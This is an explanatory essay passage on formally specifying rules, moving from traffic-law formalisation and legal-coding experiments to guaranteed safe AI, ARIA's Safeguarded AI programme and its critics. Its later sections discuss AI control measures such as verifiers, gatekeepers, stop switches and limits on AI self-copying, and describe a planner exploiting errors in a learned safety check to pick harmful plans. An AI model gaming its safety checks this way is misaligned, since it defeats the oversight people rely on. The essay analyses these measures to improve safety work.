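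Formalizing other rules also meant choosing numbers. A driver must not "endanger" someone with priority. In the formal version, the other car must not reach the shared part of the junction within one second, or have been there within the last half second. The other car must also not have to brake noticeably within 15 metres. At a stop sign, the car must stand still for three seconds no more than a metre before the line. About 90 per cent of recorded vehicles obeyed this rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign. Those that broke it typically rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line.

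The stop-sign formula also depends on an assumption outside it, that the scene contains only one junction. The formula requires the car to have stopped at a line at some earlier time but doesn't limit how much earlier, so on a route with two stop signs, stopping at the first would also satisfy the rule at the second. To avoid this, the researchers make the one-junction assumption and suggest that a real car should update the scene frequently. The formula would miss violations if somebody reused it to check a whole journey.

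The formula also has a gap when four cars arrive together at an unmarked crossroads. Each has another car on its right, so each has to give way. Human drivers usually settle this with a wave, but all four cars can satisfy the formula by waiting for ever, because it forbids entering dangerously and never requires anyone to enter.

### Fewer rules, or ranked ones

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua at Mobileye proposed a small set of physical rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead of translating the traffic code. RSS has five principles. A car should not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way when that would cause a crash. It should also take care where it can't see far, and avoid any crash it can without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues claim that road users won't collide if they all follow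 the rules and the physical assumptions hold.

The RSS safe distance resembles the one above, but also allows for the car behind speeding up, at a rate c, before it reacts:

d = vt + ½ct² + (v + ct)²/2a − w²/2b

With the motorway study's parameters, including c = 5, this gives about 20 metres at 130 km/h. With c = 3, and if the car behind can be relied on to brake at only 4 metres per second squared while the one in front might brake at 8, the distance is about 101 metres. A regulator that adopted every RSS equation would still have most of the decision left to make, because it would have to choose the parameter values.

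RSS is shorter than a formal traffic code partly because it covers less. It is about avoiding collisions and doesn't require keeping an emergency lane clear, so the owner of an RSS-compliant car could still be fined. Maierhofer and colleagues also point out that RSS has no legal basis, since it doesn't derive from national law.

Neither approach settles what a car should do when it can't obey all its rules at once. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed rulebooks for such cases. A rulebook ranks rules by priority, and each rule scores how badly a drive breaks it. One drive is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one. The ranking can be partial, so a regulator could fix the highest priorities and let manufacturers rank the remaining rules. Researchers who formalised Queensland's overtaking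 rules also used priorities to resolve conflicts, according to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021).

Suppose a broken-down van blocks a car's lane next to a solid line. If "don't cross a solid line" ranks above "make progress", the car waits behind the van indefinitely. If the order is reversed, the car crosses as soon as the other lane is clear, even if that saves only two seconds. Most people would want it to wait briefly and then cross, so the progress rule needs a threshold, such as ignoring delays of less than a minute.

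Ranking the rules saves a lot of writing. Thirty rules have 435 pairs that might conflict, and one ordered list settles them all. But the higher-ranked rule in each pair then wins regardless of the circumstances.

### Do different people write the same rules?

Maierhofer's teams each produced one formalisation, which can't show how much depended on who wrote it. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this in 2013 by asking 52 programmers to write software that issues speeding tickets, which enforces what looks like the simplest traffic law. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, reports that the programmers worked without collaborating and used the recorded speeds from an hour-long commute. They also had exact data on the speed limits.

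The programmers, computer science students at the US military academy West Point, had two weeks. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed. For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one ticket for each sensor reading above the limit. The written specification reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

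Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes one of the programmers' questions, whether consecutive readings above the limit are one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who speeds for ten minutes has committed either one offence or 600. Police officers with speed guns never had to answer that question, so the law didn't specify an answer. The programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses, as most officers do.

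After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and she would accept it if she could build in an exception for herself. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be lenient and incomplete. If so, a faithful translation of the text into code would be stricter than the law as it is enforced in practice.

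The students had no legal training, but legally trained people also encode rules differently. Witt and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic, a language for obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. They worked separately in the first week. In the second, they spent two hours agreeing on basic terms, then encoded different sections separately. They had up to seven and a half hours each week.

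*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a similar experiment with two groups of four law students in Bangladesh. The students received training and a fixed procedure for turning sentences into propositions. Researchers monitored them on some sections, then left them to encode others independently.

| Condition | Same propositions | Same rules | Same rules after matching equivalents |
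|---|---|---|---|
| Three assistants, working separately | 4% | 0% | 17% |
| Three assistants, after agreeing terms | 58% | 1% | 39% |
| Two student groups, independently | 47% | 18% | 38% |
| Two student groups, with monitoring | 89% | 87% | 97% |

The first two columns exaggerate the disagreement because they include differences in naming and layout. For instance, one assistant treated "research or study" as a single proposition, while another split it up. The last column removes many such differences, but agreement is still below 40 per cent in every condition except the monitored one.

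The effect of the help is uncertain because people encoded different sections with and without it. In both experiments, they worked without help on exceptions to copyright, such as fair dealing for research, and with help on the basic rights and what infringes them. The exceptions may be harder to encode. Monitoring may also have led the two groups towards the researchers' reading, and agreement doesn't show that a reading is correct.

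The 2025 paper gives an anecdotal rate of four to five pages of legal text a day for a proficient coder, with very high burnout. At that pace, one person would need about five months of working days to code 500 pages, not counting the time to check the result. Mistakes can be far more expensive than the coding itself. Legal errors in Australia's automated "robodebt" system produced hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts and led to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

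### Why exceptions are expensive

A rule with k independent yes-or-no conditions has 2ᵏ possible cases. Each added condition doubles that number, so a table with a verdict for every case soon becomes too long to write.

A default with ranked exceptions can be much shorter. In the copyright example, one rule forbids people to copy a literary work they don't own, another permits fair dealing for research, and a third line states that the second rule outranks the first. The bedroom rule could work in the same way, with each line overriding those above it:

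1. If someone is asleep in the bedroom, stay out.
2. If the smoke alarm is sounding, you may enter.
3. If somebody is testing the alarm and someone is asleep, stay out.
4. If the sleeper calls, you may enter.

These four lines cover all 16 combinations of the four conditions. They also translate into an ordinary formula, G((s ∧ ¬q ∧ (¬a ∨ e)) → ¬b), where q means the sleeper is calling and e means somebody is testing the alarm. Each further exception adds one line but doubles the number of combinations.

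Only some rules can be shortened like this. Ten conditions give 1,024 cases, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign "allowed" or "forbidden" to them. Since m binary digits can encode at most 2ᵐ of these assignments, most need a description about as long as the full table in any language. The rules people write are usually much simpler, because an exception tends to depend on one or two conditions.

A short list also applies to cases that its author never considered. If a real fire starts during an alarm test, line 3 keeps the robot out of the bedroom. The list took little effort to write, but someone still has to think of that combination to find the mistake. An author filling in a 16-row table would at least have had to look at it.

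### When to stop writing clauses

Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. In a 2002 model by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi, the parties build a contract from basic sentences, much like atomic propositions, and each sentence costs something to write. The parties leave out a clause when writing it would cost more than it saves. These omissions make contracts incomplete in two ways. A rigid contract doesn't adjust to circumstances, like a rule that keeps the robot out of the bedroom even during a fire. A contract that leaves discretion doesn't specify exactly what to do, like an instruction to keep the house in good order.

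A simplified example shows how the number of clauses worth writing depends on what they cost. Suppose each event that a specification doesn't cover would cost £1,000 if it happened, and a clause to deal with it costs £10. If the most likely event has a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, the first six clauses are worth writing, but the seventh would save only £7.81 on average. Halving the cost of a clause makes only the seventh worth adding. But if the probabilities fall more slowly, in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, halving the cost roughly doubles the number of clauses worth writing. The effect of cheaper drafting on the length of a specification therefore depends on how quickly the unusual cases become rare, which nobody has measured for household tasks.

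Parties to a contract can leave gaps because courts add terms that any reasonable person would have expected, and custom settles many questions before they reach a court. Traffic law fills its gaps with a general duty not to endanger others or obstruct them more than necessary. Maierhofer's teams drew on this duty for their rules about traffic flow, merging vehicles and danger at junctions, and each time they had to replace it with specific conditions.

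Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI in 2019, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compare the reward a designer gives an AI system to a contract, and argue that it will be incomplete for the same reasons. Designers can't foresee every situation, thinking through the ones they can foresee takes effort, and some of what they want is hard to measure. One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot has no reason to go round it. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention the vase would go round it, knowing that the employer, and if necessary a court, would treat care for the vase as part of the job.

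They conclude that designers should not rely only on writing better rewards. AI systems would also need to fill the gaps as people do, by predicting what the surrounding community would approve or condemn. They recognise that the comparison has limits, because a worker already knows the community's norms and has reasons to care about its sanctions, whereas a designer has to build both into the AI system.

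A court can also wait until something has gone wrong to interpret a contract and order compensation. Hartzog told Ars Technica that with automated enforcement, all the judgement has to go in beforehand, so its designers have to predict the circumstances. Anyone who wants a proof before a robot acts has to do the same. They can let the robot consult a learned model of what people would accept, but the proof would then show only that the robot follows the model's predictions.

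## What does the evidence imply for plans to make general AI safe through specifications?

Some AI researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI system meets a safety specification before it acts. The evidence is encouraging for specifications about memory errors, passwords or a single protocol, because people can state those exactly and AI can now write most of the proofs. It is discouraging for specifications that have to define harm to people, because nearly all the work goes into the definitions, as it does with "good order" in task C. Proponents accept much of this and disagree with critics mainly about how far cautious rules, learned definitions and narrow guarantees can overcome this difficulty.

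### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the general plan. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world around it.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
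- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a neural network proposes a cleaning route for the household robot. The verifier takes the route, a model of the house and the bedroom rule, and rejects the route unless it can prove that the route obeys the rule. Nobody has to understand the network, because the verifier checks its output. A general AI system would need the same kind of check, but with a far larger world model.

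The guarantee applies to the real world only to the extent that the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε at one in a million, this lower bound is about 92 per cent for a day, but only about 7 per cent for 30 days. The true probability may be much higher, since a modelling error need not lead to a violation. The same paper suggests approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, which helps if somebody corrects the model in between.

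### From no specification to everything people want

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the household robot.

| Level | Specification | For the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The robot does whatever its training led to |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions | Residents watch it work and rate it |
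| 2 | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | "Keep the house in good order" |
| 3 | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | The bedroom rule |
| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | G F o, with a network deciding whether o is true |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | A long definition of o that residents check clause by clause |
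| 6 | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | The same definition, written by the residents |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | Good order for any household, now or later |

The scale ranks levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked, and includes no cost estimates. Most of the verified software in earlier sections belongs around level 3. The Signal proofs resemble level 5 in method, since models drafted the security statements and experts reviewed every one, but they cover a single protocol. Level 7 is the hardest to defend as a goal, because if Dodds is right that no coherent specification of a web browser exists, we have little reason to expect one for everything people want.

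Dalrymple and colleagues themselves write that specifications become harder to create as AI systems work in more general and open-ended settings. They don't claim that every useful system needs level 7.

### What would somebody have to define?

The paper sketches eight applications, which show how much the work varies:

| Application | What the specification requires | What somebody still has to define |
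|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | The two programs are equivalent, and the new one lacks listed kinds of security flaw | Which parts of the programs' behaviour must match |
| Self-driving car | It obeys a rulebook, with a smaller set of rules for a backup system | The rules, their ranking and all their parameters |
| DNA synthesis | It rejects sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxins, and accepts beneficial ones | "Could help", "beneficial" and an acceptable risk |
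| Medical diagnosis | It diagnoses precisely and recommends effective treatment | "Effective", for patients who want different things |
| Household robot | It cleans, organises, fetches, adapts to a person's needs and harms nobody | "Clean", "organised", "needs" and "harm" |

The sketch of the household robot's world model lists home layouts, tasks and the robot's own constraints. It leaves out people and pets, although the specification is about harm to people. This is a minor fault in a short illustration, but fixing it would mean modelling what the people and pets in a home might do.

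For behaviour that nobody can predict accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues propose nondeterminism, in which the model lists things a person might do and the verifier checks the plan against all of them. But if the list includes stepping in front of the robot at any moment, the verifier may reject every plan that involves moving. If the list omits this, the proof doesn't cover a resident who does it. The author faces the same choice as with the kitchen door that might stay shut for ever.

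Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, proposed a more physical approach in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, and prove from the laws of physics that each one meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these "provably compliant" parts into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. The approach starts with hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware they run on. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest using AI to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary software that a verifier can check.

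This plan needs a specification for every type of part, a description of how the parts connect, and a physical model that includes what an attacker might do. Engineers can write many of these once and reuse them. A chip with a remote stop switch, one of the proposal's near-term examples, might have this rule:

G(stop → F[0,1] G off)

After a stop signal, the chip must switch off within one second and stay off. Even with this rule, an engineer can make the most common mistake in the logic experiments, because leaving out the second G would allow the chip to switch on again. But the rule has only two propositions, and an engineer can test both. The larger system still needs a specification of what it should do, which proofs about its chips don't provide.

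### How the UK's Safeguarded AI programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, has been running a programme based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI, since 2024. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs first.

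In November 2025, the programme dropped its machine-learning strand, which would have funded a team to develop AI for this workflow. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple had come to expect many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon "by default", and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen.

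Nora Ammann, the next director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that the £18 million set aside for machine learning has gone to tools for modelling and verification. She says the programme changed direction because AI has progressed quickly and timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

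Ammann chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and the potential unusually strong. In an earlier programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall protecting connections between power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure. Feedback also comes faster in information technology than in physical industries, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly.

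Neither director cites the cost of specifications as a reason for the change of plan, so the change isn't evidence that this cost defeated the original programme. But specifications are prominent in the new plan. As AI takes over more of the proof work, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding ways to help people express goals that are tacit or spread across several groups, and to show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also includes research on how people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. The plan presents all of these as open problems.

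### Is a ban shorter than a task description?

A safety specification may not need to describe the task. A robot can learn to tidy from examples, and the specification only has to forbid dangerous ways of tidying. If these prohibitions are short, the difficulty of defining "good order" matters much less for safety than for planning.

For memory safety, the argument works. As the fuzz-test proofs showed, one definition of a memory error serves every program.

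"Cause no harm" also has a short formula, G ¬h, where h means "the robot causes harm to a person". As with o in task C, nearly all the work is in defining h, which requires definitions of both harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical definitions of each, but say that neither is easy to formalise in general and that people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

Their harder example is a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would avoid the need for such a model, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise describes safety as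 less well defined and more dependent on context for chatbots, and for AI that recommends treatments to doctors, than for robots.

One way to make harm more precise is to compare an action with doing nothing, which Ammann gives as an example of the specifications the programme wants to support. A simple version is:

P(harm if the robot acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing keeps it from being blamed for a fall that would have happened anyway. But somebody has to define "nothing". For a robot halfway across the kitchen with a pan of hot soup, it could mean standing still, letting go, or never having picked up the pan. A robot that ignores a choking resident also passes, because the outcome is the same as if it had done nothing.

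The argument also doesn't cover every use proponents have in mind. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, not only for bans. Their medical system has to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, so one that stayed silent would fail.

Specifying the whole system instead of each part saves work. Nobody can state formally what makes a set of pixels a pedestrian, but an engineer can require that the car doesn't hit pedestrians. This leaves people less to audit, as with the short theorem about the xv6 console. The world model still has to include the pedestrians and the camera's mistakes, so some of the difficulty moves there.

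### Will AI write the specifications?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in AI to make good specifications easier to produce. AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Omohundro goes further and expects that AI will soon build systems with verified safety proofs quickly and cheaply.

The projects of 2026 support the prediction about proofs, and the newest models make few errors when they translate short, precise statements. Drafting a specification has therefore become easy for many tasks, but checking that it matches what people want has not become as easy. Models missed about one faulty translation in six, and people approved losing plans.

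Suppose an AI system writes a household specification of 1,000 clauses in a minute. If a resident needs two minutes to consider each clause, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours, or 100 hours for three residents, before they discuss any disagreement. A tool that showed them only the 50 most doubtful clauses would cut this to 100 minutes each. The residents would then depend on the tool to select the right clauses, and if the same model had also written the specification, it might miss the same problems in both steps.

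The programme assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without being blindly trusted, but Ammann acknowledges that how much they can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. A proof checker removes the need to trust whoever wrote a proof, but no comparable program checks whether a definition of harm matches what people meant.

### What does caution cost?

A specification can be simple if it is stricter than necessary. Nobody can specify exactly which behaviours are safe, but it is enough to describe a smaller set of behaviours that are all safe. Dalrymple and colleagues call such specifications conservative. In an extreme version, an AI system has no incentive to influence the outside world or even learn about it.

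*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, by the US research organisation RAND, proposes data centres that would protect trained AI models from the most capable states by using minimal, purpose-built components, one-way data links and formally verified protocols. This cautious design would require operators to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. Those limits may be worthwhile for a building whose purpose is to guard something. They would make a household robot safer too, but would also prevent it from learning about changes in the home, such as where a new lodger keeps things.

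Strict rules also aren't always safe. A robot that may never enter the bedroom, for example, couldn't help someone there during a fire. To know that a strict rule allows only safe behavior, someone has to think about the situations where inaction does harm. This is easier for a firewall, which can usually block a doubtful connection without harm, than for a car or a nurse.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that developers also have a commercial reason to skip expensive safety measures. They respond that guaranteed safety could become cheaper with use, because each new system costs much less to verify once people have found good specifications and built the verification tools. This is plausible for memory safety and processor models, which thousands of programs share, but less plausible for good order, because each household needs its own definition and may have to revise it. Reusing specifications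 also doesn't restore the usefulness a system loses by following a strict rule.

### Can a system learn the specification?

If people can recognise success without defining it, a program might learn the definition from their choices or ratings. A level 4 specification has this form and would let a planner work with G F o immediately.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, however much data there is. If a resident always puts cups in the cupboard, the reason could be tidiness, dust or a child who breaks things. These reasons explain the behaviour equally well but call for different actions when the cupboard is full. As with other learned rewards, residents also can't audit the result as they could a list of rules.

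A planner also tends to find the learned definition's mistakes. Suppose 10,000 harmful plans would each score higher than the best safe plan, and the network wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. About ten of them will pass, and a planner that looks for the highest score will choose one of these. The proof will still be valid, because the chosen plan does satisfy the network. Yet an error rate of 0.1 per cent would look excellent in a test on randomly chosen plans. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A powerful planner therefore needs a more accurate specification than a weak planner does.

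A system can also keep several candidate specifications and assign each a probability. The bedroom rule might mean that the robot must not enter while someone is asleep (60 per cent likely), that it must also leave if someone falls asleep (30 per cent), or that it must stay out all night (10 per cent). A plan that satisfies only the first two readings has a 90 per cent chance of being acceptable. A plan that satisfies all three is acceptable whichever is correct, but gets less cleaning done.

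This is a good way to handle an ambiguity that somebody has noticed, but it doesn't help with a case that every candidate reading omits. None of the three readings covers the smoke alarm, so a plan that satisfies all of them scores 100 per cent even though it keeps the robot out during a fire.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which the paper also discusses, treats the problem as a game between a person and an AI system. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the system does best by watching, asking and accepting correction. A verifier could try to prove that the system benefits the person in this game. Somebody would still have to specify how people's behaviour reveals their preferences, including when they are tired, mistaken or being polite. This specification would replace one of what the household wants. It may well be shorter, and many households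 could use the same version, but a mistake in it would affect all of them.

### Proofs about the world

Much of the criticism of these plans concerns the world model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, while the most serious threats involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can describe exactly. For example, engineers formally checked the Perseverance rover's onboard software for internal faults, but proved nothing about its 2021 landing on Mars. About half of Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If every failure had a single cause, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

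DNA synthesis is the most disputed case. Dickson argues that to prove a new sequence is harmless, a verifier would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a person has about 36 trillion cells. The verifier would also need detailed data about the body's starting state, which may be even harder to get than the equations for the simulation.

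In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) agrees and says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing program and gave feedback on the guaranteed safe AI paper, so the criticism comes from someone who knows the methods and broadly likes them.

The dispute arises partly because Dalrymple and colleagues describe two different specifications. In one passage, they propose machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". Engineers could give such a machine a list of forbidden sequences and prove that it always checks the list. Biologists would have to decide what goes on the list and how close a match counts, but nobody would have to simulate a body. In another passage, they call for a system to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. The critics'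 objection is strong against this second specification but mostly doesn't apply to the list.

Omohundro replies that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system, and gives the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on an ideal spring. Its total energy E never changes, so if the spring has stiffness k, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from the centre. This bound holds for all future time, and proving it requires no simulation. The reply is correct, but the argument depends on knowing the exact law that governs the spring, and nobody has a comparable law for a virus in a human body.

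In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro says that people should design systems so that somebody can verify their safety, instead of trying to verify existing ones. This is good advice for firewalls, chips and laboratory machines, but it is less useful where the public is the difficult part of the system. Omohundro also concedes that the transition to provably safe technology could be very hard and might cause deaths.

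Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if such a system can exist, so can a sufficiently accurate world model. This doesn't quite follow, because a verifier has to judge every plan the system might propose, while an attacker needs only one that works and can choose one whose success depends on few uncertain facts. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that no one can interpret, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to trade off accuracy against interpretability.

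Hatfield-Dodds makes three further points:

- Even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Guaranteed safe AI has an answer to this, because it can check each output and leave the network alone.
- A world model moves the problem without solving it, since someone has to show that the model matches reality. It would be better to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and his co-authors respond that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them, so regulators and the public can challenge them.
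- Handwritten or extracted software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so somebody will still build the riskier systems.

The reply about stating assumptions is fair, but it supports writing them down, which doesn't require a proof. A proof adds certainty that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A power grid has thousands of interacting parts, so that inference is easy to get wrong and worth checking. For a chatbot's advice, most of the doubt is about the assumptions, and a proof would remove little of it.

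Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, and expects that checking this would involve continual physical inspection. Ammann lists the same difficulty among the programme's open problems, and Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-detecting hardware is meant to solve it. Most of this work is checking and maintenance, which would be needed even with a perfect specification.

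### Would narrow guarantees be enough?

The most modest defence of these plans is that useful guarantees needn't cover everything an AI system does. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in one place, for a limited time or until someone switches them off. They consider such partial successes plausible even if the most ambitious plans fail. Omohundro argues that provable hardware would allow firm limits on an AI system's computing power and its ability to copy itself.

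These specifications avoid most of the difficulty with open-ended tasks because they don't mention the task. A stop switch leaves the definition of harm to the person who presses it, who can judge events as they happen, like a court in a contract dispute. But the switch only helps if someone notices the harm in time, and it can't take back advice that a million people have already read.

Narrow guarantees are also not enough for people who hope to avoid general AI by using AI only to write verified tools. Hatfield-Dodds considers this plan unstable, because a user can ask a tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically and ask again. This loop turns the tool into an agent, and a proof about the tool's code does not show whether the agent's actions are wise.

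In 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving asked experts in formal methods whether these methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). The survey bears on how quickly narrow guarantees might spread to compilers, operating systems and chips. Even unanimous optimism among the experts wouldn't show that anyone can specify safe behaviour for a general AI system.

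Irving forecasts that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips will be verified by 2027. The forecast is easiest to believe for compilers, since CompCert has existed for years and a compiler's job has an exact definition. Verifying Linux is a much larger step. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded project to verify about 1,200 lines of the kernel with AI assistance. The code sets up encrypted connections for WireGuard, a program for private networking, and the project aims to prove that the code follows the published protocol and is free of memory errors.

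The whole kernel has roughly 40 million lines. At xv6's ratio of 240 lines of proof per line of source code, it would need about 9.6 billion lines of proof, or 53 times as many as Claude wrote for all the fuzz tests. Most of the kernel's code is drivers for hardware that a given computer doesn't have, so a proof for a particular machine would be far smaller. AI systems can also write proofs in parallel, and their output has grown so quickly that the amount of proof needed is a weak reason to dismiss the forecast.

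The forecast also depends on what "verified" means. Proving that Linux never makes a memory error would need almost no new specification beyond a model of the hardware. Proving that it does what its users need would require specifying what thousands of drivers and system functions should do, including the odd behaviour that existing programs rely on.
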